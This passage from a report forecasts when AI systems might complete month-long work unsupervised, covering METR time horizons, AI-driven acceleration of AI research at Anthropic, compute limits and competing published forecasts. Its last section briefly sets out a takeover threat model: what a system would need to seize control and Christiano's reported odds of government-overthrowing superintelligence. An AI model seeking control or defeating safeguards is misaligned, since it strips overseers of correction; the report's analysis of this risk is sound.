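The dates above are for METR's tasks. For the same OpenAI models, Naam found that the 80% horizon derived from benchmarks was 33 times as long as the horizon on real research work. If that gap stays constant, a system will reach a horizon of one work-month on real work only when its test horizon is 33 work-months. That takes about five more doublings (log₂ 33), which add 18 months at the faster pace and 35 at the slower one. On the faster trend, the forecast date for a one-work-month horizon moves from September 2027 to early 2029.

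The 33-fold gap is probably too large for a 50% horizon. OpenAI's October success rates imply a gap of about 12-fold, which would add 13 months. Allowing for impossible tasks could reduce the gap to sixfold, which would add nine months instead.

Unlike a constant gap, which delays every level by the same amount, a growing gap delays higher levels more. Naam argues that the gap is growing, and OpenAI's success rates in March and October imply that its real-work horizon doubled about every five months. If a system's real-work horizon started at 1/33 of METR's 27 hours and doubled at that rate, it would reach a work-month after 38 months and a work-year after 56, compared with 28 and 40 months if the gap stayed constant. The five-month figure comes from only two dates, and the mix of tasks changed between them, so these numbers are more useful as an illustration of the effect than as a forecast.

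### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, so AI progress may speed up. METR investigated this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

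METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

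Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates of acceleration from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The first explanation would mean that some of the measured acceleration isn't real.

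METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

These judgements matter most for a forecast, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), this included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public models alone would support a weaker conclusion. Mowshowitz accepts that their scores could fit a single jump at the Mythos generation with no lasting change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

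Doubling the overall pace requires far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally to growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms requires both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights labour and experiments equally, tripling the rate of discovery without extra computing power takes nine times (3²) as much labour.

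Improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates the speed-up needed today at tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and people are not always good judges of their own productivity.

If the acceleration compounds, it brings distant dates forward far more than near ones. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a work-month after a little under nine months, hardly sooner than before, but it reaches a work-year after 17 months instead of 22. Even infinitely many doublings would fit within 36 months, at which point the formula gives an infinite horizon. No real system would have an infinite horizon,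 but the example shows how a small assumption about acceleration can dominate a long-range forecast.

A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same speed-up twice. Companies used AI to help build the models behind the 3.6-month doubling time, so only further acceleration should shorten it.

### Limits on computing power and feedback

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the fast pace of 2024 and 2025 would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, and could not continue once it took up a sizable share of their computing budgets. By November 2026, METR's data showed no such slowdown in 50% horizons.

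The post's longer-term argument is still untested. Companies can't keep buying chips at an exponentially growing rate for much longer, because doing so would cost trillions of dollars after 2030. If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months for one more year and then returned to seven months, systems would still reach the work-month threshold in September 2027, but they would reach the work-year threshold in mid-2029 instead of autumn 2028.

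Financing could become a constraint before 2030. The industry analyst Dylan Patel discusses whether more than $10 trillion of AI investment by the end of the decade could cause a sovereign debt crisis in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026). According to the interview, a general shortage of chips might not slow the leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, because they earn more from each unit of computing power than others do and can therefore outbid them.

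Scarce feedback is a different kind of limit, because it makes it hard to train models to choose research directions. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts and understanding as well as proofs, and Patel quotes Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence of AI systems being able to ask powerful questions. AI companies mainly want changes that make training more efficient or models more capable, and they can test for these. A system that can't ask deep questions could therefore still speed up AI research by persistently trying and combining known ideas.

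This argument is good for improvements that researchers can test cheaply, but weaker for decisions that only a full-scale training run can test, since no company can afford thousands of those runs. It also doesn't show that agents can take over choosing what to pursue. OpenAI reports that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of its agents' output in August. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

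### What the published forecasts date

OpenAI's first milestone is its least demanding. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. In September, it announced that it had reached the goal by its own measurements.

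The definition doesn't specify a success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention, so they presumably complete multi-day tasks only some of the time, or with help. This is compatible with the milestone, which allows human direction, but falls well short of long-horizon autonomy.

OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions, though OpenAI says the system would still work under human supervision. Both dates are targets, and OpenAI itself defines the goals, measures progress towards them and announces when it has met them.

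The AI Futures Project forecasts a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. On 10 November they all predicted this would probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

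The forecast uses several methods. Extrapolating from the speed-up reported by staff gives mid-2028, and extrapolating from the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated gives late 2027. The forecasters' own model, restricted to scenarios in which AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast, gives a median of February 2027. These methods provide less independent support than their number suggests, because they mostly use data about the same company, and METR's redacted assessment was the largest single influence on the forecast.

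Patel's forecast changed even more. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel still thinks that current models can't automate white-collar work in general. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says they lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. The forecast therefore depends on automated research producing those abilities.

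Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep improving AI research on a roughly fixed stock of computing power and data, with each improvement making the next one easier. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. Erdil's two forecasts are consistent, because a 20% chance of a very early date leaves most of the probability for much later ones.

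| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A research intern that works under human direction | September 2026, which OpenAI says it met |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher, under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
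| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Much of the apparent gap between 2027 and 2040 exists because the forecasts are for different events. The estimates for 2029 are the most directly comparable, and they still differ, from 20% to more than 50%, but even the lower probability would justify preparing now.

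None of these forecasts uses this report's working definition. An automated researcher would probably meet that definition for AI research, but a system might complete month-long software projects without supervision well before a company would replace its best researchers with that system.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Continuing the long-run trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because progress had recently sped up. By February, with Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon had gone through about half of the doublings forecast for the year in a few weeks, and Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours.

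METR's November figure of 27 hours is within the January range and far below the March guess, although it comes from different tasks. The March revision relied heavily on one model, whose horizon METR could only place between 5.3 and 66 hours. A single measurement that imprecise should change a forecast only a little unless other evidence supports it. Cotra did have other evidence, from agents that had completed very long but unusually well-specified software projects.

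The AI Futures Project has also overestimated AI progress in some forecasts and underestimated it in others. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was already speeding up research by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They have not settled on an explanation for this error.

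Forecasters can use this record to estimate the size of their errors, but it gives them no reason to shift their forecasts earlier or later. A forecast of when systems will complete work-month projects should therefore cover a range of years, even though the formula gives a single month.

### Capability, deployment and catastrophe

A capability may exist before anyone outside the company can measure it. METR's 27-hour horizon is for public models, and companies use stronger ones internally. If a company keeps a new model internal for four months before release, the capability exists about one doubling time earlier than the public trend indicates.

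Companies may not deploy a system without oversight until long after it becomes capable of working that way, if they ever do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use a new technology well. They compare it with electricity, which brought factories large gains only after owners redesigned buildings and production around it. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, made a similar point in May, when a new METR record caused excitement online. On this view, a record won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control.

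AI companies can adopt AI very quickly even if the wider economy adopts it slowly. At the start of 2026, the median user among OpenAI's researchers made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median user was using more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. These researchers understand the technology, can check much of its output and have a strong incentive to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore least reassuring about automated AI research, where a system could affect its successors before most other businesses had adopted it.

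A catastrophe could become possible on a different date from either of the others. A person could use a system for a severe attack before any system can complete a work-month project unsupervised. A developer could also cross a capability threshold while the risk remains low, as METR thought plausible for Anthropic's models of mid-July. To take over, a system would also need access, a tendency to seek control, and safeguards weak enough to defeat.

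Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. The probability that such a system will actually overthrow the government is lower.

Both Christiano and the AI Futures Project assume no deliberate slowdown. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that the effect of a slowdown depends heavily on its scope, because restricting a single model can delay its deployment while barely changing how soon another model reaches the same level. After the company restricted work on its Astra model, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on that class of models fell by 59% within a week. But researchers moved to other models, and the increase in computing power allocated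 to those models offset about 85% of the fall.
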